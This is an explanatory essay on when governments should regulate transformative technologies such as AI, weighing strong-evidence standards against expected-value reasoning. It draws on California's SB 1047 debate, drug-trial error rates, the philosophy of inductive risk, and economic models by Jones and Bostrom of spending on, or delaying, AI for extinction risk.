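# Strong Evidence or Expected Value: How to Decide Whether to Regulate a Transformative Technology

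## What do the two sides disagree about?

Governments often have to decide whether to regulate a new technology before anyone knows how much harm it will do. The decision is hardest for a *transformative technology*, one that could change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, because regulating it badly could forfeit very large benefits and failing to regulate it could allow very large harms. Some people hold that a government should not impose costly rules until it has strong evidence of harm. Others hold that it should consider both how likely the harm is and how much is at stake, and regulate if the expected benefits of doing so exceed the costs, even if the harm is unproven. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a main subject of this argument, and most of the positions appeared in the debate over a California bill in 2024.

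### The fight over SB 1047

The bill was Senator Scott Wiener's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, which passed both houses of the state legislature at the end of August 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was at first one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, or a version of such a model adapted through further training that cost more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision; or comparably grave harm.

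Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer could not have released a model that posed such a risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue. These duties would have applied even if no catastrophe had happened and there was no proof that one was coming. The drafters excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere, so in effect a developer was responsible for the *marginal risk*, the risk its model added to what was already possible without it. A California State Assembly staff analysis of an earlier version called the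 requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, disagreed. In a letter to Wiener on August 7, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also objected that the standards and tests developers would need to comply did not exist yet. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren, put both points to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 15, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). After the Assembly amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo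 (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that there was still "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time". They preferred federal control of the physical tools to keep people from making weapons with AI's help.

In their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology trade association NetChoice and its co-signers called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties, but called the damage to California's economy "all too real".

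Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by their cost and computing power, not by the actual risks of the system or the setting in which people used it. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security" while putting stringent standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. A lack of proof that AI is dangerous was not his main objection. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and that California might well act alone, provided it acted on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener, in a statement on the California State Senate website, complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and rejected any implication that it had no empirical basis.

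Lofgren welcomed the veto. A framework for AI risk, she said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose". Those are two tests, and a bill can pass one and fail the other. Much of the confusion in the SB 1047 debate came from critics who moved between them, from "nobody has shown the harm" to "nobody has shown that this rule would prevent it". (California did pass a narrower law on frontier AI the following year.)

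Five days before the veto, seventeen academics, most of them computer scientists, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), which became the standard statement of the case for more evidence. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", then "the evidence of the associated AI risks should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that passing significant legislation without clearly understanding the risks might do more harm than good.

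They still wanted governments to act. They called for public investment in research on a broad range of risks, from scams to biological weapons, measured by marginal risk. They wanted more transparency from developers, perhaps including a registry of capable models, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of real-world misuse. They also called for work on technical defences and a series of meetings to bring a divided field together. The meetings would produce a catalogue of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a catalogue of possible policies, and finally a "blueprint" setting out which measures the government should consider if a model shows a particular capability or a particular harm occurs. The blueprint is attractive because people who disagree about whether a capability will ever arrive could still agree on what to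 do if it does.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. They noted that an existing database of AI risks had arguably met the call for a catalogue before Bommasani and colleagues' article came out. They also objected that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed commercial ties; a later note on the article acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The ties are a reason to read the article with care, but they do not settle whether its central sentence is right. The objection about vagueness is stronger, because the article also never defines "highly committal" or "high".

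### The terms of the argument

An *evidentiary standard* is how strong the evidence for a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it. A civil court can make a man pay for a broken window if he more likely than not broke it, but a criminal court must acquit him unless the same evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that he did.

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about who scratched a floor, and neither has a photograph from the day the tenant moved in. With the same evidence, the tenant gets the deposit back if the landlord has to show that the tenant did it, but the landlord keeps the money if the tenant has to show that the scratch was already there.

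*Expected value* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose a cyclist has a $1,000 bicycle in a city where thieves steal about one bicycle in twenty each year. Going without insurance has an expected cost of 0.05 × $1,000 + 0.95 × $0 = $50 a year. Full cover for $30 a year is therefore worth buying, even though the bicycle very probably won't be stolen that year.

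In regulation, a *false alarm* means regulating against a harm that would not have occurred, and a *missed harm* means failing to regulate against one that does. Making a smoke detector more sensitive means fewer missed fires but more false alarms, and regulating on weaker evidence involves the same trade-off. Only better evidence reduces both errors, which is why people on either side of the AI debate want more testing and reporting.

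The cyclist knew the local theft rate, but under *deep uncertainty* informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Parents face this when they try to choose school subjects for a six-year-old with the job market of 2060 in mind. Anyone can still estimate the child's chances of becoming a radiologist, but it is not obvious how much to rely on that estimate.

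The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules. Its weak form says that lack of full proof is no reason to delay protection. A cook who throws out a jar of mussels because it smells wrong, without having it tested, is following this form. A version of it appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Someone can accept the weak form and still ask for quite strong evidence, as long as they don't ask for certainty. The strong forms shift the burden of proof to the promoter of an activity, who must prove that it is safe, as when a school bars every home-baked cake from a class party until the parent who made it has shown that it contains no nuts.

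### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not take a side and makes no specific policy recommendations.

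The disagreement is close to a choice between a false alarm and a missed harm, but acting early risks more than a false alarm. It can also produce a rule that addresses a real harm, does nothing to stop it, and stays in force. Newsom raised this kind of objection to size thresholds. Stronger proof that AI can help people build weapons would not have answered him, because he was asking for evidence about the remedy.

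The dilemma is also sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the empirical evidence robust for cybersecurity and for harms from AI-generated media. They say the evidence for risks that may come with future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A demand for strong evidence is therefore easy to meet for fraud, but if evidence means a record of past harm, the demand may be impossible to meet in time when a catastrophe depends on a system nobody has built yet.

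### Four questions in one

In the SB 1047 debate, people who said we need more evidence and people who said we cannot wait were answering at least four different questions, often without saying which.

One disagreement is over how high the standard of evidence should be. Lofgren asked for a "sound evidentiary basis" and Bommasani and colleagues for a "high" standard. Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect harms that are hard to measure or unprecedented. None of them named a level, so two people could both endorse a high standard while one meant near-certainty and the other meant something like the civil court's "more likely than not". A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that anyone truly committed to evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers for action, and that anyone who refuses invites the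 suspicion of wanting no regulation at all. That seems a fair test of seriousness, although a critic could reply in good faith that the science does not yet support any particular trigger.

The two sides also disagree about whether the bar for regulating should depend on the stakes. A fixed bar treats a 5% chance of a skin rash and a 5% chance of a thousand deaths alike, since neither harm is probable. Under expected value, a larger possible loss lowers the *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which regulating has a higher expected value than not regulating. A later California State Assembly hearing paper described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment but potentially catastrophic or even existential, and raised the question of how the legislature should weigh them. Under a fixed bar, the remoteness of those risks would be enough to decide against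 regulating, however severe the harm might be.

Bommasani and colleagues require more evidence the more a policy commits a government. An expected-value calculation also allows for this, because it includes the burden of the rule. Their standard leaves out the size of the harm, though they plainly care about it elsewhere in the article, where they want early warnings in place before more powerful models can have "devastating consequences". Tying the evidence required to the burden of the rule also only helps if people agree on that burden. They disagreed about the burden of SB 1047, and no amount of research into biological weapons would have settled the matter. The Assembly's staff saw light duties on a few rich companies, while Lofgren saw a restrictive law that would lead developers to stop releasing their models for others to build on.

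Much of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. The industry letter's signatories judged the risk by observed harm, and called it theoretical because no mass-casualty event had occurred. They applied this standard inconsistently, since they also cited academic research which concluded that language models cannot learn independently and so pose no existential threat. That conclusion was inferred from studying models, not from observed events. If such research counts as evidence of safety, research that finds danger should count too. Institutions in other fields readily use different kinds of evidence. Drug regulators want clinical trials, and central banks set interest rates based on forecasts.

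Bommasani and colleagues would accept more kinds of evidence than the industry groups, since their blueprint would let a demonstrated capability justify a response, as well as a demonstrated harm. Newsom wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which involves some prediction of where they are heading. More speculative forecasts face stronger objections. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from AI with human-level general abilities is not meaningful, because there are no past data against which to calibrate it. The commentary in Transformer conceded that nobody had yet seen AI cause a catastrophe and answered that, ideally, nobody ever will. A standard that accepts only observed harm will never allow a society to prevent a harm that it could not tolerate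 even once. This is a strong objection to counting observed harm alone, but it does not show that any particular model or forecast is good.

The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. This decides the case under deep uncertainty, because neither side can meet a demanding standard and the side with the burden loses. Lofgren assumed that the sponsors of a law must show the need for it. SB 1047 would have divided the burden by requiring developers to look for unreasonable risk and take reasonable care against it, while requiring the Attorney General to bring the lawsuit. Some companies have since put the burden on themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers added these safeguards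 because they could not show that the models were safe, even though they had not shown that they were dangerous. If they had required proof of danger before acting, the same test results would have meant no additional safeguards.

### How far apart the writers are

Almost everyone in this debate takes a position between making governments wait until people have died and making them ban whatever nobody has proven safe. Lofgren and Eshoo thought SB 1047 lacked an evidentiary basis, but they supported its protections for whistleblowers and welcomed its public reporting requirements. Newsom promised "proactive guardrails" in his message vetoing the bill. Bommasani and colleagues distance themselves both from people who call for strong regulation against extreme risks and from people who want no regulation. The industry letter's signatories come closest to demanding observed harm before any regulation,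 but they were lobbying against a particular bill rather than setting out a general theory of when to regulate.

Supporters of earlier action make concessions too. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care rather than proof of safety, so it fell well short of the strong precautionary principle. Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable and accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone restrictions on developers. The commentator in Transformer wanted governments to make companies write safety commitments and keep them, but thought it was too early to specify their content in law.

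The two camps agree most about rules that would produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, says policymakers can help research by setting up more "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. But the camps still disagree about when to pass such rules. Bommasani and colleagues wanted further study of which companies a disclosure rule should cover and what those companies should have to disclose. Casper and colleagues would pass disclosure rules now, because they think the studies will lack the information they need without them.

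## How can a small chance of great harm justify regulation?

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule for a new technology that would cost the economy $10 billion. If the technology turns out to be dangerous, it will cause a loss of $2 trillion, and the rule would prevent 30% of that loss, or $600 billion. If the technology turns out to be harmless, the $10 billion is wasted.

Call the probability of danger p. The rule then saves 600 × p on average and costs 10 for certain, so it is worth having when p is above 10/600, or about 1.7%. For any rule that costs C and averts a fraction e of a loss L, the government should regulate when

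p > C / (e × L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. A government that used it would pass this rule at a 2% chance of danger, while agreeing that the technology is 98% likely to be harmless. At a 1% chance it would turn the rule down. The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Case | Cost of the rule | Possible loss | Share of loss averted | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
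| Original example | 10 | 2,000 | 30% | 1.7% |
| Weak remedy | 10 | 2,000 | 3% | 16.7% |
| Costly rule | 200 | 2,000 | 30% | 33.3% |
| Modest harm | 10 | 40 | 30% | 83.3% |

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he worried that it would avert little of the harm. The danger must be ten times as likely to justify a rule that averts 3% of the harm as to justify one that averts 30%. A rule that averted less than half a percent would not be worth having even if the danger were certain. Evidence that a rule works can therefore matter as much as evidence that the danger is real.

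The cost C has to include both the paperwork and everything the rule takes away, such as useful products that never reach the market. Much of the argument about advanced AI is over how large these losses make C.

### How much evidence does it take?

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of danger after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

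Suppose the government initially puts the probability of the danger at 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. The threshold for justifying the rule is 1.7%, or odds of about 1 to 59. Reaching it requires evidence that is about 3.4 times (199/59) as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A single failed laboratory test would be enough if dangerous systems fail the test 68% of the time and harmless ones fail it 20% of the time.

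A government that wanted to be 95% certain the danger is real would need odds of 19 to 1. If it started from odds of 199 to 1 against, it would need evidence about 3,800 (19 × 199) times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Six failures on tests of the same quality would not be enough, but seven would. This assumes the tests are independent. If they share a flaw, the later failures add little to the first.

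A low threshold can make regulation unstable, because weak evidence can also push the probability of harm back below it. If the system that failed the first test passed a second one of the same kind, the probability would drop to about 0.7% and the rule would no longer be worth its cost. A legislature that acted on every test result would keep passing and repealing the same law.

### A fixed bar puts a price on mistakes

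In the example, a false alarm wastes 10. A missed harm loses the 600 that the rule would have saved, minus the 10 that the government didn't spend, for a net loss of 590. A missed harm is therefore 59 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is odds of 1 to 59.

The same arithmetic, run in reverse, shows how a required probability weighs the two mistakes. Always waiting for a probability of 50% treats them as equally bad, and always waiting for 95% treats a false alarm as 19 times worse than a missed harm. The 95% bar may well be right in a criminal court, since most people think jailing an innocent man is much worse than freeing a guilty one. For the rule in the example, it means treating an avoidable loss of 600 as if it were about 10.5.

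A person who insists on 95% certainty for every rule, regardless of its burdens or the harm it might prevent, has decided how much worse a false alarm is than a missed danger without examining either. Someone could still defend the requirement by arguing that false alarms really are that much worse, or that officials allowed to act on less certainty will abuse the freedom, but both are arguments about the consequences of regulating.

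### What the best standard would be for a drug trial

Medicine has a fixed bar of this kind. Designers of drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. A "positive" trial result indicates that the drug works, so a false positive lets an ineffective drug reach patients. For a regulator, that error is a missed harm, and rejecting a good drug is a false alarm.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) points out that medicine took the conventional figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a batch of goods does not cause deaths. The paper calculates what standard the US Food and Drug Administration should use if the aim were to minimize average harm to patients.

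They measured the harm from each mistake on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death, using data on the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. For a patient who takes a useless drug, they used the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment, 0.07. For a patient who misses a drug that works, they used the severity of the disease, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted harm during the trial to the volunteers who take a useless drug and to everyone else who waits for a good one. They assumed that a drug entering the trial has an even chance of working, then looked for the number of patients and the pass mark that gave the lowest expected harm.

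For pancreatic cancer, the best trial would let a useless drug through 27.9% of the time, more than ten times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer, the best rate was 1.2%, stricter than the convention, because on these figures the average patient has slightly more to lose from side effects than from going without the new drug. The best rate was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

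Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would make 2.5% the best choice. It would need a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and about 15,000 to 25,000 patients. None of the 25 leading causes of death they studied fits that description.

The exact percentages rest on the crude assumptions that side effects do the same harm for every drug and that every drug has either one fixed benefit or none. If fewer than half of the drugs that enter such trials work, the best standard would be stricter than the researchers found. The direction of the result doesn't depend on these assumptions. The more a patient stands to lose by going without a drug, the weaker the evidence for it can reasonably be. For pancreatic cancer this means looser regulation, so weighing the stakes does not always favour caution. The researchers could also look up how much harm each disease does, but nobody can do that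 for a technology that does not exist yet.

### Does calling something proven already involve a value judgment?

A natural reply is that scientists should first establish whether a danger is real, without weighing the consequences, and politicians should then weigh them and decide what to do. Philosophers of science have argued about this for seventy years under the name of *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

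In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want far better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

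Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that it is not a scientist's job to accept or reject hypotheses. Scientists should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and being wrong about it may do more harm in some than in others. A batch of polio vaccine, for example, may be safe enough for animals but not for children.

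Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 2% has to accept that 2% is the right number, which also means judging that the evidence is good enough. Heather Douglas strengthened the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examining the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, while counting them as healthy raises the risk of missing a harm. The choice affects every probability later calculated from the study.

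A defender of Jeffrey could say that the pathologist should report which slides were borderline. Good scientists do this, and it helps, but somebody still has to decide which spots are odd enough to mention. Douglas seems right that scientists can't entirely avoid weighing errors, though they can often limit how much they do it and make it visible.

Neither view supports a single standard of proof for every decision, so it matters little to a government which one is right. If Rudner and Douglas are right, a government that asks scientists whether a harm is "proven" is asking them to weigh the two mistakes on its behalf, usually without telling them how bad each would be. If Jeffrey is right, scientists should report a probability, and the government should compare it with a threshold that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

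### The premises behind expected value, and the best objections

The arithmetic is hard to dispute once someone accepts the inputs, so most of the serious disagreement is about the premises behind them.

Not regulating is also a decision, because a legislature that votes down a bill chooses one set of risks over another. Harm that results from inaction is just as bad for the people who suffer it as harm that results from regulation. It therefore seems arbitrary to demand strong evidence for regulating but none for leaving the technology unregulated.

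The best objection is that a government forces people to do something when it imposes a rule, but not when it leaves them alone. Most people think it worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out. Similarly, a government that fines a company under a pointless rule wrongs that company, but if it fails to regulate a dangerous product, the seller is mainly to blame. Lawsuits, insurers and ordinary caution also give some protection when there is no rule.

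This is a good reason to give extra weight to the costs a rule imposes, but a poor reason to demand proof. If the government in the example counted each dollar of imposed cost as three, the threshold would rise from 1.7% to 5%. It would have to count each dollar as 57 to raise the threshold to 95%. The government should also account for other protections, since they reduce the loss that the rule could avert. But a lawsuit can't recover more than the defendant owns, so it gives little protection against the largest losses. Someone who thinks coercion without proof is always wrong will reject all of these weights, but should then also object to quarantining travellers who are probably healthy.

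The threshold in the example is so low because the loss can be far larger than the cost of complying. A developer can write a safety protocol and pay an auditor for a tiny fraction of the losses from a mass-casualty attack.

An opponent can answer that the cost of complying is the wrong thing to compare, because a rule's largest cost may be the benefits it prevents. That cost is also the easiest to overlook, since a patient who dies for lack of a drug that nobody developed never learns that the drug was possible. The benefits of a transformative technology may be about as large as its dangers, so a rule that delayed it could cost 200 instead of 10, which would raise the threshold to 33%, as in the table. The objection is right that these lost benefits should be counted. Expected value can take them into account, but nobody can assume that it will favour caution. The result depends on the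 rule, since a month of testing gives up far less benefit than an outright ban.

**Some losses cannot be undone.** If people can correct a mistake, such as a bad rule that a legislature can repeal, the harm is limited to what happens before they notice it. A permanent loss, such as extinction, has no such limit, so its L should be much larger. Permanence also makes waiting for information more valuable, which is a separate argument.

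But rules are also often hard to repeal, because agencies and companies that have adapted to them will defend them. Delay can do permanent harm too. Someone who dies of a disease in 2035 gains nothing from a cure that a slower industry delivers in 2036. Both regulating and not regulating can therefore cause irreversible losses, so the argument depends on how large those losses are. Extinction would kill everyone and prevent all future generations, which no ordinary delay would do. But once L includes all future generations, almost any probability exceeds the threshold, which is a reason to distrust the calculation as well as a reason to act.

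### Jones: what safety is worth if AI is coming anyway

The economist Charles Jones (2025) made this kind of calculation for the risk that AI causes human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He starts with the value US government agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000).

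How much to spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, people should keep giving up consumption until the last dollar buys no more safety than it is worth. If s is the share of national income that they spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, about 180 for the average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Even with these inputs, which Jones treats as low, society should spend almost 2% of its income on AI safety.

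His full baseline case assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives in ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable part. The case gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the baseline risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if the baseline case also includes concern for one future generation as large as today's population.

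Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and hard to reduce. If every other input stays at its baseline, spending becomes worthwhile in his approximate formula when the risk exceeds about a third of 1%. This is an action threshold like the one in the first example.

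The effectiveness of spending is the least certain input. Nobody has evidence on how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and the average of 8.1% partly reflects the ranges that Jones chose. The value of life is much better established. The United States has also given up a comparable share of GDP before. Jones notes that it gave up nearly 4% during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he does not claim that this was the right amount.

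Jones's calculation also assumes that AI will be developed in any case, and that spending on safety reduces consumption but never delays a cure. His result therefore supports paying for safety much more clearly than it supports slowing AI development.

In an earlier model, Jones considered how much risk would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. Presenting the findings, Jones (2025) reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, a 33% risk is worth running. If the value fades faster than that, as with his example of a fourth flat-screen television, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, people should accept a risk of about 25% even when the value of consumption fades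 faster, because a death from cancer is as bad for them as a death from AI.

### Bostrom: what a delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that launching it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Some 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths.

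Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

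The choice is rarely now or never, so Bostrom next considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes in that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so that loss is also about 2 points. The two nearly cancel, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 5%, there should be no delay. If research instead halves the risk every year, waiting is the better choice more often. The best delay is then about seven months for a 5% risk and 2.6 years for a 20% risk.

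In Jones's model, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year to reduce a baseline risk of 1%. The same risk would not justify any delay under Bostrom's formula unless safety research could remove more than 90% of it within a year. The two results are compatible because Jones counts the money spent on safety, while Bostrom counts the lives lost during the delay. An expensive but quick testing requirement would do well in both models, but a moratorium of several years would have to reduce the risk by a very large amount to make up for the people who died in the meantime.

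Bostrom's numbers depend on how much people value a very long life. If they discount future years by 3% a year, as economists often do, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. For a 50% risk that research cannot reduce, the best choice then changes from launching immediately to never launching. It changes back if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life today. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is "clear" that people alive today would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version he posted for online discussion he more accurately called this only "plausible".

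The benefits are also no better proven than the dangers. Nobody has shown that any AI system can stop ageing or cause extinction. Someone who excludes the extinction risk because it is speculative would also have to exclude the 1,400 years, and the case against delay would then be much weaker. An expected-value calculation can include both, but it has to hold them to the same standard of evidence.

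Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to build a superintelligent system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system first exists, when researchers can study it directly. He says this is not a policy recommendation, because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

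The most contested assumption is Bostrom's decision to consider only people who are already alive. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called this a central assumption that should not be the basis for society's decisions. Someone replied that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries, let alone people who may live thousands of years from now. That describes how governments behave but doesn't justify it. In another reply, the writer, apparently Bostrom himself, said that he would not argue that this is the correct stance. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

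If future generations count too, ordinary deaths during a delay matter much less than the chance of losing everyone who might ever live. Bostrom acknowledges that from this wider perspective even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Waiting would still be risky, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that background danger against the risk of launching, and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

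## Why demand strong evidence before regulating?

People who want strong evidence before a government regulates can accept the arithmetic of expected value and still not trust officials to use it. The formula works for an honest government that has the right numbers, but real officials have to guess the numbers, answer to citizens who disagree with the guesses, and resist people who profit from the result. Most of the case for requiring strong evidence is based on these difficulties.

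### Who deserves a justification?

Narayanan, one of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard, has also argued for it on political grounds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Political philosophers call this idea public justification and associate it above all with John Rawls. Narayanan and Kapoor think that any estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI is such a belief. In their view, a forecaster may hold it and a company may act on it, but a legislature can't use it to justify a ban. They give the example of a ban on open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Such a ban would take something valuable away from people who don't believe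 in the danger.

They conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". Anyone who wants a restriction must defend the estimate behind it, including against the objection that it is too high. Opponents don't have to show that their own estimates aren't too low, because nobody is proposing to restrict anyone based on a low estimate.

The principle limits government coercion but not government spending. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, contrast requiring a licence to develop certain models with publicly funding defences against AI. Both cost money, but only the licence restricts what people may do. They also say it is unclear how to quantify the harm of violating the principle. They would therefore not be satisfied by the adjustment suggested earlier for people who dislike coercion, which counts each dollar of imposed cost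 as three. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

But a state also owes a justification to the people it leaves exposed to a technology's risks. Suppose a company wants to publish a model that its own engineers think has a 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic. The company's belief that this is safe enough is also controversial, and a nurse who would have to treat the patients could reasonably reject it. If reasonable disagreement is enough to block a regulation, it should also be enough to block the model's release.

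A defender could say that a state owes people more justification than a company does because it can fine and imprison them. The defender could add that everyone imposes small risks on others without asking, as drivers do to pedestrians. Drivers do impose such risks, but under speed limits that legislatures passed over the objections of reasonable people who wanted to go faster. Taxes and wars also rest on beliefs that many reasonable citizens reject. So unless most laws are illegitimate, a law can be legitimate even if some reasonable people don't accept the reasons for it.

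Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes three features that make an intervention "extraordinary". It acts on harm that is predicted but not yet demonstrated. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose tool a criminal misuses. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule such interventions out, but they argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the higher the bar for it should be. An emergency order that forbids open models because of a predicted danger has all three, while a testing law that an elected legislature passes after debate has at most two.

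This seems like a good reason to make the sponsors of a restriction argue their case first, and to require a stronger case for a tighter restriction. But it doesn't show how much evidence they need. "Reasonable people can reject it" is a poor test of whether they have enough, because an industry with enough money can keep reasonable people in doubt for decades.

### Anyone can imagine a catastrophe

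Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. Expected-value reasoning offers no obvious way to exclude it. An invasion could destroy everything, so even a minute probability might justify an expensive defence. People can invent any number of such scenarios, and requiring evidence excludes them.

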